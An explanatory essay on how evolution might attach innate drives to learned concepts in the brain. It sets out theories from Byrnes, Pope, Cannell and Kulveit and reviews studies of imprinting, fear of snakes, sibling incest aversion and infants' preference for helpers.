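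Marblestone takes this as a sign of where evolution has put its detailed instructions. A general learning system could reuse a few cell types, but a set of specific drives would need many, because each circuit has to connect to the right sensors and produce the right response. This fits how wiring rules work, since a rule can single out only cells that carry a distinctive marker.

The inference is reasonable but fairly weak. The brainstem also controls breathing, blood pressure and eye movements, and these may account for much of its variety. The counts also depend on how finely researchers divide neurons into types. In another 2023 atlas, Zizhen Yao and colleagues found that the many neuron types in the lower part of the mouse brain, which includes the hypothalamus, are more alike than the fewer types in the upper part. Many similar types might take less genetic information to specify than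 a few very different ones. The cortex could also contain inherited structure that these counts miss, such as gradual changes in gene activity from one area to the next.

Matching particular cell types to particular drives gives firmer evidence. Liu and colleagues found that the neurons that respond to isolation and those that respond to reunion largely correspond to different types in an existing atlas of the preoptic area. When they used a gene characteristic of the isolation neurons to select and manipulate cells, they saw similar changes in social behaviour, in two strains of mice. A marker that the genome can specify therefore identifies cells that make an animal seek company. For most of the thousands of types in the atlases, nobody has yet done a comparable experiment.

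## How an innate signal becomes attached to a learned concept

A solitary mouse stops seeking company once another mouse has touched it. A person can feel lonely on seeing a photograph of a party their friends held without them, although nothing in the photograph resembles touch or its absence. In the person's case, a learned idea sets off a reaction that probably has innate roots. Researchers have proposed five ways this could happen, most of them while arguing about Turner's essay. None of the five requires DNA to specify in advance where the brain will store the idea of a party.

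### Reward

Turner's own explanation, developed with the AI safety researcher Quintin Pope, relies on reward. Suppose a toddler's grandmother keeps biscuits in her kitchen. The toddler wanders in, sees her grandmother, holds out a hand for a biscuit and tastes sugar. Her sweet-sensing cells trigger reward, which strengthens the neural connections active in the preceding seconds. Some of these run from cells that represent her grandmother to cells that start her walking. After enough visits, she asks to go to her grandmother's house even when no biscuit is in sight. She is now acting on her learned concept of her grandmother, although the only innate detector involved responds to sugar.

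The genome has to supply the detector, a reward signal that reaches much of the brain, and a rule for changing recently active connections. The signal doesn't have to target particular connections, because recent activity determines which ones change. Pope thinks most high-level goals form this way, from simple reward circuits and a person's surroundings.

Reward also strengthens connections that did nothing to produce it. In 1948, the psychologist B. F. Skinner reported giving hungry pigeons food at regular intervals, whatever they did. Most of them developed odd habits, such as turning in circles, apparently because they happened to be doing these things when food arrived. People also can't learn directly from reward about an event that nobody survives.

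Marblestone described another gap to Patel in December 2025. If flinching at an insect is unpleasant, a person will learn to avoid that situation and the actions that led to it. But this does not explain why the same person shudders when told there is a spider on their back.

### Prediction

Byrnes's theory adds a cell, or a small group of cells, that learns to predict an innate reaction. Suppose a spider scuttles towards a child and a detector in her brainstem makes her flinch. A predictor cell elsewhere in her brain receives signals from much of her cortex, along with a signal each time she flinches. It adjusts its connections until it fires just before she flinches. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024) places most of these predictors in or near the amygdala and the striatum.

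A simple rule can train the predictor. For every input that is active at the time,

change in weight = rate × (response − prediction)

The response is 1 if the child flinches and 0 if she does not. The prediction is the sum of the weights of the active inputs. The psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner used a rule of this form in 1972 to describe how animals learn what to expect. Byrnes defines the predictor's error the same way.

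Suppose the rate is 0.2, and a single input, from cells that represent a spider, is active each time she flinches. That input's weight starts at 0.

| Pairing | Prediction before | Error | Change in weight | Prediction after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.67 |

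After *n* pairings the prediction is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, so it rises quickly at first and then levels off just below 1.

The same rule weakens irrelevant inputs. If all five spiders appeared in the kitchen, the "kitchen" cells would be active too, and both the spider and kitchen weights would reach 0.46. If the child then visited the kitchen ten times without meeting a spider, each visit would multiply the kitchen weight by 0.8, reducing it to 0.05 by the tenth. The spider weight would stay at 0.46 because the spider cells would be silent during those visits.

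The predictor does not need the concept's address. Suppose four neurons represent a spider with the pattern 1 0 1 0 in Anna and 0 1 0 1 in Ben, the invented pair whose brains used opposite codes for death and holidays. A predictor connected to all four would strengthen its connections to the first and third neurons in Anna and to the second and fourth in Ben. The same DNA could build both predictors, because the location and code of "spider" come from experience. The DNA would have to specify where the predictor sits, which broad areas send it input and which cells signal the flinch. All of these are fixed enough for markers on cells to identify.

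Patel asked how the predictor could respond to a spoken warning when it had never been trained on one. Marblestone answered that the predictor and the detector have different inputs. The detector responds only to something like a small, dark shape moving fast towards the body. The predictor receives signals from the world model, where the spider cells are active when a person sees a spider, hears the word or thinks of a room that had spiders in it. Marblestone imagines a separate predictor for every innate reaction that matters, such as laughing or tasting salt, and Asterisk reports Byrnes's estimate that there are perhaps hundreds to thousands.

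People can acquire such reactions from words. In 2001, Elizabeth Phelps and her colleagues told volunteers that they might get an electric shock when a square of a certain colour appeared. Nobody got one, but the square made them sweat slightly and increased activity in the left amygdala. This result fits the theory, but it does not show that the kind of predictor Byrnes describes produced the response.

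For a thought to cause a shudder, the prediction also has to trigger the reaction. Byrnes proposes that the brainstem often produces the predicted reaction. Otherwise, if the child thought about spiders ten times and nothing happened, the learning rule would reduce her weight from 0.67 to 0.07 and she would lose her fear. When the brainstem produces the predicted reaction, the error is zero and the weight does not change. Byrnes also suggests that the brain nearly stops these predictors from learning while a person is imagining something.

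A predictor can also learn from the wrong thought. In Byrnes's example, someone is daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider appears at the edge of their vision. The learning rule alone would connect the alarm to the thought of Taylor Swift. Byrnes thinks an orienting reflex prevents this by turning the person's eyes and attention to the spider before the predictor learns. He is less sure of this step than of the detectors and predictors.

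Animal brains contain some of the necessary parts. According to Asterisk, a fruit fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of its main centre for learning associations. This arrangement could train many predictors separately. Songbirds provide evidence that reward signals can depend on something learned. A young bird memorises an older bird's song, and some of its dopamine neurons then respond according to how closely its own notes match the memory. The song comes from the older bird, so the genome cannot have specified it.

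A learned detector might train the next one, so a crude cue can lead to a concept that it does not detect. Asterisk describes a 2012 computer model by Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman that started with a simple detector for one thing moving another. The model used this cue to learn what hands look like. It then used hands to learn where people are looking, since people tend to look at what their hands are doing.

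But there must still be an innate reaction for each predictor to forecast. If no fixed circuit responds to sunk costs, a predictor has no signal from which to learn that concept.

### Imprinting

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, replied to Turner that evolution had solved the access problem many times through what he calls proxy matching. An innate circuit responds to a simple cue during an early sensitive period. Its activity selects whichever learned circuit is active at the same time, and the learned circuit gradually takes over. The cue only has to distinguish the right learned circuit from the others while they are all still immature, so it does not have to describe the finished concept.

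His main example is imprinting, in which a young bird learns to recognise and follow its mother. In 1873, Douglas Spalding reported that newly hatched chicks would follow any moving object, including him. He kept three chicks hooded until they were nearly four days old, and they fled from him in terror when he took the hoods off. He was sure they would have run to him a day earlier.

Konrad Lorenz made imprinting famous with greylag geese. He left some eggs with the mother and hatched the others in an incubator, so those goslings saw him first. He then put all the goslings under a box and lifted it. The goslings hatched by the mother ran to her, and the others ran to Lorenz.

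In the 1950s, Eckhard Hess measured the sensitive period in ducklings by letting them follow a moving decoy around a circular track. They imprinted most strongly 13 to 16 hours after hatching.

The innate cue is crude. Giorgio Vallortigara and his colleagues (2005) hatched chicks in darkness and then showed them points of light that moved like the joints of a walking animal. The chicks preferred these to points that moved at random, but they liked points that moved like a cat as much as points that moved like a hen. Mark Johnson and Gabriel Horn found in 1988 that chicks raised in the dark preferred a stuffed jungle fowl, the wild ancestor of the chicken, to one whose parts had been rearranged. The chicks did not prefer the fowl to a stuffed polecat, even though polecats eat chicks.

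The chick learns something much more precise. Justin Wood (2013) raised chicks in chambers where the only object was a virtual one, shown on a screen from a narrow range of angles. The chicks could usually recognise it from angles they had never seen. Antone Martinho and Alex Kacelnik (2016) showed ducklings a moving pair of objects that were either identical or different. About two thirds of the ducklings later preferred to follow a new pair with the relation they had seen. The result has drawn published criticism, but if it holds up, imprinting can attach to a relation between objects as well as to their appearance.

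Brain damage can separate the innate preference from the learned one. In an experiment reported in 1984, Horn and Brian McCabe damaged part of the chick forebrain. Chicks that had imprinted on a rotating red box lost most of their preference for it, while those that had imprinted on a stuffed fowl kept much of theirs, presumably because an innate preference for hen-like shapes survived elsewhere in the brain. This supports Cannell's view that two circuits are involved.

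Other results suggest that the innate preference still influences chicks after they have begun to learn. Johnson, Johan Bolhuis and Horn (1985) let chicks imprint on a box, and by the next day the chicks' preferences had shifted towards a fowl, although they had not seen one.

Ordinary reward does not explain imprinting well either. Joseph Kovach and Hess (1963) gave chicks electric shocks while they were near a moving object. At 18 hours old, the shocked chicks followed the object more than other chicks did. At 48 hours old, shocks made chicks follow it less, as one would expect of a punishment.

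Byrnes (2022), in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, uses his predictor to explain imprinting. In his account, the bird's midbrain contains a crude detector for mother-like objects. Each time this detector fires during the sensitive period, it trains the predictor to respond to whatever the bird is seeing. The learning rate then drops permanently to zero, so the predictor keeps responding to that one object and can reward the bird for staying close to it. Byrnes calls this plausible but says he has not read the imprinting research closely. A fixed end to learning is too simple, because chicks that have had nothing to imprint on stay able to imprint for longer, and some early preferences can change.

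Imprinting typically goes wrong when a young animal attaches to something else that matches the cue. Goslings have followed boots and boxes. Zebra finches raised by Bengalese finches later court Bengalese finches. People who reared whooping cranes for release used to dress as cranes so that the chicks would not become attached to humans, and the young birds then followed a light aircraft on their first migration. Such mistakes are rare in the wild because the nearest large moving object is nearly always the mother.

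Cannell applies the same idea to human emotions such as jealousy. He suggests that attraction first makes people pay close attention to someone, and that innate responses to smiles, gaze and tone of voice then help to pick out the learned concept of that person being attracted to somebody else. He offers no experiments, and his account is far harder to test than which object a chick follows.

### Signals from the body

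Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, thinks Turner started at the wrong point in evolution. Organisms without neurons find food and avoid danger, and a genome can guide the growth of a single cell into an elephant. Evolution had therefore built complicated control systems long before the cortex existed. In his view, it could connect the cortex to these older systems, so it did not have to define goals from scratch inside the cortex's world model.

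An innate signal becomes attached to a learned concept through interoception, the sense of the body's internal state. The cortex receives signals about heart rate, hormones and hunger, and learns to predict them along with sights and sounds. A concept that helps predict a change in the body becomes linked to that change. For example, merely thinking about a dangerous-looking stranger with a weapon activates the older fear system, and the person can feel the result.

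Kulveit combines this with predictive processing, a theory in which the brain tries to reduce the mismatch between what it expects and what it senses, either by changing the expectation or by acting on the world. He proposes that the genome fixes a few expectations, such as not being hungry. The brain can't revise a fixed expectation, so when the person is hungry, it has to find food. In doing so, it learns about shops and restaurants, which then matter to the person because they affect hunger.

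Turner agreed that his essay should have discussed these older systems, but he asked Kulveit how he knew that they gave the genome access to abstract concepts. A racing heart at the thought of an armed stranger shows that the link exists in adults, but not how it formed. Something, such as pain or an innate detector, must also have changed the heart rate the first time. Kulveit's account therefore seems to need the same kind of starting signal as Byrnes's. It mainly adds that the older systems can do elaborate calculations before they send the cortex anything, so the signal may contain more information than one from a looming-shape detector.

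Bodily signals are also ambiguous, because a heart races from fear, exercise and desire. Donald Dutton and Arthur Aron reported in 1974 that men who met a female interviewer on a high, swaying bridge were more likely to telephone her afterwards than men who met her on a low, solid one. They concluded that the men had mistaken some of their fear for attraction. But the men chose which bridge to cross, so those on the high bridge may have been bolder to begin with.

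### Examples that a concept must fit

One reader of Turner's essay suggested that the genome could identify a concept by examples. As a deliberately unrealistic illustration, suppose DNA stored ten pictures of trees. Once the brain had developed, some mechanism could show it the pictures and look for the neuron that responded most strongly to all ten. A circuit could then connect to that neuron, wherever it was. The examples would only have to fit "tree" better than any other concept in the brain, without defining exactly what counts as a tree.

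The reader thought the same method could find "death", a state that follows serious illness and pain, resembles dreamless sleep and leaves others unable to affect the world. A concept that fits all of these descriptions is probably death, even though none of them defines it.

Turner objected that illness and unconsciousness are also learned concepts, so the genome would first need a way to locate those. He thought the proposal, like many ideas in AI safety, sounded plausible only until someone tried to build it. Pope added that cultures have very different ideas of death, and that children often have to learn from adults that it is bad and permanent. If the aversion were hard-wired to the concept, it should appear as soon as a child acquires it. In his view, people can work out that death is bad from everything else they care about, just as he would hate his arm to turn into a balloon animal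 even though evolution never prepared him for that possibility.

The reader replied that cultural differences matter little as long as the core properties are the same. For example, people who believe in ghosts still agree that a dead lion can't kill them. He conceded that the fear of death might come from other fears, and he expected only a few things to be hard-wired.

No one has described how a brain would store the examples or carry out the search. Both problems become easier if the examples come from the world instead of from DNA, which is roughly what happens in Byrnes's theory. Each time an innate detector fires, it marks the current moment as an example, and the predictor finds the cells that were active at most of those moments. This version can use only examples that an innate detector recognises.

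### Whether this counts as access

Turner doesn't dispute that birds imprint or that innate signals shape what people learn. He replied that imprinting depends on things the bird can see or hear, which he had never claimed were inaccessible to the genome. To refute him, someone would have to name a proxy that matches a thought such as "this person is cheating me" closely enough to explain why people care so much about punishing cheats, and he could not think of one.

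Cannell answered that the cue is sensory only at the start. Once imprinting is complete, the bird's response depends on a learned circuit, so the genome has in effect located a concept in the brain. When Turner doubted that this was reliable, Cannell agreed that it works only in a normal early environment, and he counted the errors that occur otherwise as evidence for his theory.

Part of the disagreement is about words. Richard Ngo remarked that what one person calls roundabout, another might call direct. A trained spider predictor nearly meets Turner's strict standard for a detector, although it may also respond to centipedes and to a dark corner of the basement. But the genome did not specify that the predictor would respond to spiders in particular, and in a world of scuttling toys it would have learned to respond to toys instead.

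The remaining disagreement is about which concepts the method extends to. Fear of spiders is easy to explain because spiders look much alike and the sight of one can set off a reaction. Cheating is harder to explain, but a cheated child may already be angry because someone took her toy, and a predictor of anger could learn to respond to cheating in general. In that case, she would be angry at the loss first and learn the idea of unfairness later. Turner's request for a proxy is fair for sunk costs, because nobody has suggested a reaction that could start the process.

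### The wish for approval

Marblestone told Patel that Byrnes's theory could answer Sutskever's question about how evolution makes people want good standing. Marblestone's example was the embarrassment he would feel if the AI researcher Yann LeCun heard him describe LeCun's theory badly. Evolution could not have prepared him for podcasts or LeCun, so some innate signal must become linked to the learned idea that an important person is displeased.

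Byrnes made a first attempt at an explanation in 2022. A predictor that has learned to predict a cringe from the thought "someone is punching my stomach" should also respond weakly to "someone is punching his stomach", because the two thoughts share many neurons. The older parts of the brain would then have a signal about another person's feelings. But if the predictor kept learning while the person watched others, the learning rule would remove this response, because the watcher isn't punched and the prediction error is therefore negative.

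The 2024 version deals with this by controlling attention and learning. Suppose someone called Zoe walks into the room.

1. Innate detectors for faces, voices and movement switch on a signal that another person is present. Predictors can also switch it on when Zoe is absent but comes to mind.
2. The signal briefly turns attention away from the observer's own body. Any feeling that the world model now represents is one that it associates with Zoe.
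3. A predictor that learned from the observer's own pleasure responds to this feeling. It does not learn during these moments, so the response survives.
4. A circuit in the hypothalamus or brainstem combines the two signals. If another person is present and the predictor reports pleasure, Zoe seems pleased.
5. The circuit converts this into reward, depending on whether Zoe is a friend or an enemy and on how important the meeting feels.

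Byrnes draws the last step as a diagram, but a product captures the main idea:

reward = *F* × *A* × *P*

Here *F* runs from −1 for an enemy to +1 for a friend, *A* is the observer's momentary arousal and *P* is how pleased or displeased the other person seems. With invented numbers, a friendly boss (*F* = 0.5, *A* = 0.8) who looks pleased (*P* = 0.5) produces a reward of 0.2. An equally friendly and pleased neighbour who matters less (*A* = 0.2) produces 0.05. A rival (*F* = −0.5, *A* = 0.8) who looks equally pleased produces −0.2, so seeing someone else pleased can be unpleasant for the observer.

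This explains compassion and spite, and Byrnes uses timing to extend the explanation to the desire for approval. The circuit responds most strongly when someone makes eye contact or says hello, which is usually when that person is thinking about the observer. The observer therefore gets the most reward when the other person is pleased while thinking about them, and learns to want to be liked without the genome having to encode a detector for being liked.

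Byrnes previously thought that people want approval in proportion to how much they admire the person giving it. He now thinks the desire depends more on how important the encounter is, since people want the approval of a boss they only mildly admire.

In 2025 Byrnes extended the theory to norms. Imagining a friend's approval should produce a little reward, because predictors respond to thoughts. Someone alone in a room might then enjoy wearing clothes their friends admire. He suspects that people imagine how they look to others thousands of times a day, but he has no measurements. One reader objected that approval alone could not have started the habit of punishing people who break harmless norms, since nobody would expect approval for it until the habit existed. Byrnes replied that people first get angry with those who obstruct them, and others learn to read anger as a sign of what a person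 values. Showing anger at a norm-breaker then becomes a way to earn approval from people who like the norm.

Byrnes is confident about the innate detectors and the predictors. He calls his account of attention newer and the specific social circuits speculative, "oversimplified at best". He does not know where the signal for another person's presence is, but guesses it may be in the medial preoptic area, where Liu and colleagues found the neurons that respond to isolation and reunion. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), he still describes the cell groups at the centre of his circuit as hypothesised. The latest version of the theory, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), is a preprint subtitled "a sketch".

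Rats will free a trapped companion, but only if they are on friendly terms with it. Byrnes admits that this behaviour does not require a circuit for reading feelings, because rats might simply find another rat's happy squeaks rewarding.

A simpler explanation is that people learn to value approval. The people who feed and warm a baby often smile as they do it, so smiles could become rewarding in the same way as the grandmother's kitchen. In 2022, Byrnes gave several reasons to think that the drive for approval is innate instead. Children want admiration from an early age, even when it brings them nothing. Adults would rather hear that Tom Hanks admires them than that an obscure official does, even if the official could help them more. He believes that the drive exists in every culture and that its strength varies between people as hunger does, with some psychopaths apparently lacking it.

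None of these reasons rules out learning. By the time a child can show off, she has had thousands of meals from smiling adults, so she could have learned the wish. People also keep wanting money they will never spend, and money is certainly a learned reward, so a lasting desire need not be innate. Some psychopaths lack the wish, which is better evidence that part of it is innate if they had ordinary childhoods, but they might just as well differ in how strongly they respond to reward or punishment from other people.

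Researchers who study norms have a similar dispute. Cadenas (2023), in *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution*, argues that approval and disapproval have influenced cultural learning since early in human history. This would be true whether approval is rewarding from birth or becomes rewarding later. Heyes, in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, rejects the common view that people inherit mental mechanisms specialised for norms, and thinks the evidence better supports a cultural explanation. If she is right, the genome might supply only a general interest in other people and some ordinary rewards, and children would learn the rest.

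Byrnes suggests an experiment to test the first step of his circuit. Researchers would locate the brainstem cells that detect faces or other signs of an animal's own species, trace where they send signals and study each target. If one group of cells became active at the sight, sound and smell of another animal, it would be a good candidate for his signal that someone else is present.

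## Three human dispositions followed through development

If innate signals train learned concepts, parts of an adult disposition should appear early and the rest only after particular experiences. Psychologists have looked for such parts in the fear of snakes, sexual aversion to siblings and the preference for people who help others. A snake has a distinctive shape, but nothing in a boy's appearance reliably marks him as someone's brother, and recognising help requires working out what another person is trying to do.

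### Fear of snakes

Rhesus monkeys that grow up in the wild are afraid of snakes, but most that grow up in a laboratory are not. In the 1980s, Susan Mineka, Michael Cook and their colleagues found that most laboratory-raised monkeys became intensely afraid of snakes after watching a wild-raised monkey panic near one, and were still afraid three months later. The next question was whether laboratory-raised monkeys would learn to fear anything that seemed to frighten another monkey.

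Cook and Mineka (1989), in *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, answered this question with edited videotapes. They filmed two monkeys reacting in terror to a live snake and a very large toy one, then replaced the snake with either a smaller toy snake or silk flowers, so the frightened behaviour was identical on both sets of tapes. The viewers were 22 laboratory-raised monkeys, aged 4 to 11, with no experience of snakes or flowers. One group watched the snake tapes and the other watched the flower tapes, in 12 sessions over three to four weeks.

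To measure fear, the researchers placed food behind an open box and timed how long a monkey took to reach over the object inside, up to 60 seconds. They also counted signs of distress, such as grimacing or retreating to the back of the cage. Before seeing the tapes, the monkeys reached over toy snakes about as quickly as over wooden blocks. Afterwards, the snake group hesitated much longer over the toy snakes and showed more distress, while the flower group still reached quickly over the flowers. The difference in reaching times works out to a partial eta squared of about 0.25, which means it accounts for about a quarter of the variation that remains once the experiment's other effects are set aside.

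In a second experiment, 20 laboratory-raised monkeys each watched the monkeys on the tape panic at one toy, either a crocodile or a rabbit, and stay calm with the other. Those that saw fear of the crocodile came to fear it, but those that saw fear of the rabbit did not come to fear the rabbit and were a little calmer with it at the end than at the start. The effect was larger this time, with a partial eta squared of about 0.4.

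In an earlier experiment, monkeys learned about as quickly from videotaped flowers as from toy snakes when the pictures signalled food. The difference appeared only when the monkeys were learning fear, so the flowers were not simply hard to notice or remember.

Experience can also protect against fear of snakes. *How observing others influences the subsequent acquisition of fear of bodily sensations* describes an experiment in which Mineka and Cook let monkeys watch another monkey behave calmly around snakes. These monkeys later learned less fear, or none at all, from a frightened monkey.

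It is unclear what the monkeys recognise. Cook and Mineka considered whether they inherit a complete picture of a snake or respond to a set of alarming qualities, such as sliminess and sudden movement. The toys were dry and still, which counts against the alarming qualities, but the researchers did not think their results clearly supported an inherited picture. A long, low body would be a simpler cue that fits both toys. Cook and Mineka also acknowledged that there was little direct evidence that snakes or crocodiles had preyed on the monkeys' ancestors. They suggested testing primates that evolved without dangerous snakes. If natural selection explains the result, those primates should learn to fear snakes no more easily than flowers.

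In 2013, Quan Van Le and colleagues reported recordings from single neurons in two macaques that had grown up with no known contact with snakes. Many neurons in the pulvinar, a visual relay deep in the brain, responded faster and more strongly to pictures of snakes than to faces, hands or simple shapes. This is what one would expect if the pulvinar contained an innate detector for snake-like shapes, though two animals is a very small sample.

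A detector of this kind need not cause fear by itself. In 2009, Judy DeLoache and Vanessa LoBue tested human infants for both the detector and the fear. Babies aged 9 to 10 months reacted no differently to films of snakes than to films of other animals. In a second experiment, infants aged 7 to 18 months saw a snake and another animal side by side while hearing a voice. They looked longer at the snake when the voice was frightened than when it was happy. The effect disappeared with still photographs, so movement seems to matter to infants, although Cook and Mineka's monkeys had learned from motionless toys.

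Pupils provide another measure because they widen when a person is aroused. Hoehl, Hellmer and colleagues (2017), in *Itsy Bitsy Spider…*, found that six-month-olds' pupils widened more at pictures of spiders than of flowers, and more at snakes than at fish. They took this as support for an evolved readiness to develop these fears. Denzer (2018), in a commentary also titled *Itsy Bitsy Spider…*, objected that they had given no zoological or fossil evidence that spiders and snakes threatened early humans, and disputed the link between wide pupils and fear. The second objection matters more for values. Pupils also widen when people are interested or thinking hard, so the infants may have been curious rather than afraid.

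LoBue and Karen Adolph argued in 2019 that infants notice snakes quickly and watch them closely out of curiosity, not fear, and that psychologists have too often mistaken attention for fear. An experiment by Cat Thrasher and LoBue (2016) supports this view. They showed infants aged 6 to 9 months films of a snake or an elephant, paired with a frightened or happy voice, and occasionally startled them. People usually startle more strongly when they are frightened. The infants startled fastest during the snake film with the frightened voice, but they startled less strongly, and their hearts beat more slowly, which is typical of attention.

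The quick attention to snakes continues into childhood. Bownds (2008), in *innate fear of snakes in young humans*, describes a touch-screen task in which three- to five-year-olds searched for one kind of picture among eight of another. They paid more attention to snakes than to flowers, frogs or even caterpillars, whether or not they had seen snakes or pictures of them before.

The rival view is that people inherit a fear system tuned to certain dangers. Ohman and Mineka (2001), in *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness*, proposed such a system, centred on the amygdala, which responds automatically to ancient threats and is largely unaffected by conscious reasoning. Much of the human evidence comes from adults who learned to expect an electric shock after seeing certain pictures. Their skin response to snakes and spiders often took longer to fade than their response to flowers, though some laboratories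 could not reproduce this. *Fear Conditioning to Subliminal Fear Relevant and Non Fear Relevant Stimuli* reports that adults learned to fear subliminal pictures of wallabies, small, harmless relatives of kangaroos, as readily as those of snakes. Adults have heard many stories about snakes, so neither result is strong evidence about what is innate. The monkeys provide better evidence because the researchers controlled what the animals had seen.

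The monkey and infant studies suggest that attention to snake-like things, and a readiness to associate them with fear, can appear without relevant experience. The fear itself has to be learned, usually from others. The attention can therefore be called "encoded" in the sense that an innate detector produces it, but the adult's fear is encoded only in the looser sense that it develops reliably.

### Sexual aversion to siblings

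Most people find the thought of sex with a brother or sister disgusting. In 1891, the Finnish anthropologist Edvard Westermarck proposed that people lose sexual interest in anyone they grow up with. Siblings usually grow up together, so this loss of interest would prevent most inbreeding without requiring a child to know what genetic relatedness is. But every society teaches children that incest is wrong, which makes it hard to separate Westermarck's effect from the taboo. The best natural tests come from unrelated people who grew up like siblings and were free, or even obliged, to marry.

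On many Israeli kibbutzim, or collective farms, children used to sleep and eat in a children's house, in small groups of about the same age. Members of a group were allowed to marry one another, but Joseph Shepher (1971) found only 14 such marriages among 2,769 marriages of people who had grown up on kibbutzim. According to *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?*, eight of these couples had joined the same group only after the age of six. Shepher concluded that close contact in the first six years of life prevents attraction.

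Fourteen is a small number only if many more such marriages would otherwise have occurred. As an invented example, suppose a person had four possible partners in their own group and 200 altogether. Random choice would then produce about 55 marriages within groups. If there were 1,000 possible partners altogether, it would produce about 11, slightly fewer than Shepher found. Critics also pointed out that women often married men a few years older, who would have been in another group, and that military service introduced young people to many others at about the age they began looking for a partner.

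In 2009, Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai took a more direct approach by interviewing 60 people who had grown up in this system. Hardly any described an aversion to members of their group, and many remembered being attracted to someone in it. These were memories of adolescence, sometimes decades old, but they fit indifference or restraint better than the strong disgust most people feel at the thought of sex with a sibling.

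In Taiwan, some families adopted a girl, often as a baby, and raised her with the son she was expected to marry. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf used old household registers to compare these marriages with ones in which the bride joined the family as an adult. His data eventually covered more than 14,000 women. Couples who had grown up together had fewer children and were more likely to divorce or be unfaithful. A taboo cannot easily explain this, since their parents had arranged the marriages.

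Bad treatment in childhood might also explain why women adopted as future daughters-in-law had fewer children. They often had low status in the household, and neglect by their future parents-in-law might have led to poorer health and worse marriages. Wolf replied that women adopted at a later age had more children, as Westermarck's hypothesis predicts. But they had also spent fewer years in a household that might have treated them badly, so age at adoption alone does not separate the two explanations.

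Wolf thought the first three years mattered most. *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?* casts doubt on such precise limits. Twelve of Shepher's 14 couples had joined the same group after the age of three, so his reasoning could equally well have supported a limit of three years instead of six.

Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, turned to real siblings. They proposed that the brain keeps a running estimate of how closely related each familiar person is, which they called a kinship index. The index would affect both how much someone helps that person and how disgusting sex with them seems. They predicted that it would depend on two cues:

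- Seeing one's own mother care for a newborn. This is a very reliable sign that the baby is a sibling, but only older siblings can see it.
- The number of years two children live together while their parents look after them. This is a weaker sign, and younger siblings have to rely on it.

More than 600 people answered questions about their families, how often they helped each sibling, how disgusting they found the idea of sex with that sibling, and how wrong they thought incest between other siblings was. Among people who had not seen their mother care for the sibling as a baby, those who had spent more years with the sibling helped more, felt more disgust and disapproved of incest more strongly. The correlations were modest, at about 0.25 to 0.4 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), and the samples ranged from 185 people for helping to 47 for moral disapproval. Among people who had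 seen their mother with the baby, years together made no difference.

Older siblings could have had both cues, so Lieberman and colleagues compared the cues in this group. The table shows how strongly each cue correlated with the older sibling's attitudes, first by itself and then after controlling for the other.

| Cue | Helping a younger sibling (128 pairs) | With the other cue removed | Disapproval of incest (30 people) | With the other cue removed |
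|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saw mother caring for the newborn | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Years living together | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.01 |

The first cue predicts both attitudes even when the second is removed, but not the other way round. The result for helping is fairly firm, but the result for disapproval comes from only 30 people and is borderline statistically significant.

Lieberman and colleagues found that disapproval of incest rose with the years people had lived with a sibling of the other sex, but not with a sibling of their own sex (correlation −0.01). This is evidence against the explanation that happy or traditional families both keep siblings together longer and make them disapprove of incest, since such an upbringing should have produced a correlation for both kinds of sibling. Years together also predicted people's attitudes towards siblings they knew to be adopted or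 step-siblings, so the aversion seems to depend on time lived together even when people believe they are not genetically related.

Later results are less consistent. *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion* reports the opposite pattern, in which years with a same-sex sibling affected disgust and moral judgement, while years with an other-sex sibling did not have the expected effects. Its sample was too small to explain why, and some of its stories featured brothers and sisters, which may have biased the answers. Growing up together also does not always prevent incest. *Characteristics and risk factors for sibling incest* notes that siblings commit sexual abuse within families more often than fathers or stepfathers do, although this does not show how common such abuse is among all siblings.

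Lieberman and colleagues argue that people cannot learn the cues to kinship from scratch. To discover which cues predict relatedness, a child would first have to know who their relatives are, which is the problem the cues are supposed to solve. So evolution must have specified the cues. This argument rules out learning kinship by observation alone, but it does not show that the brain estimates relatedness at all. A much simpler inherited rule could reduce sexual interest in anyone who was around every day during childhood. That rule would explain the effect of living together for years on sexual interest, but not why living together also goes with more helping, or why its effect disappears when someone has seen their mother with their baby sibling.

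The cue from the mother is harder for the genome to specify, because she is a particular person whom the child has to learn to recognise. No inherited circuit can encode her face. The genome might instead supply a reaction to babies' cries and small bodies, and a strong attachment to whoever feeds and holds the child. A circuit could then respond when the child repeatedly encounters that person together with signs of a baby. Lieberman and colleagues describe what their system computes but not which neurons compute it, and nobody has found the circuit.

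The aversion depends on experience, since growing up with someone determines who becomes its object. A brother and sister who grew up apart would have neither cue. If Lieberman and colleagues are right, the cues and the rule for combining them are innate, and a person learns whom they apply to, much as a duckling learns which bird to follow. The aversion is encoded in the sense that it develops reliably, and it is plausible but unproven that innate detectors for the cues are encoded too.

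### Helpers and hinderers

A baby who prefers helpful characters would be better evidence for an innate moral value than one who stares at snakes. Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom reported such a preference in 2007. They showed infants a puppet show in which a wooden shape with large eyes tried and failed to climb a hill. In some scenes a second shape pushed it up from below, and in others a third shape pushed it back down. After repeated viewings, an experimenter offered the infants the helper and the hinderer and recorded which one they reached for.

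All twelve 6-month-olds and fourteen of the sixteen 10-month-olds chose the helper. In a control version, where the climber had no eyes and did not move by itself, the infants showed no preference between the shape that pushed it up and the one that pushed it down. The researchers concluded that babies evaluate others by how they treat a third party, before they can talk and probably before anyone has taught them to.

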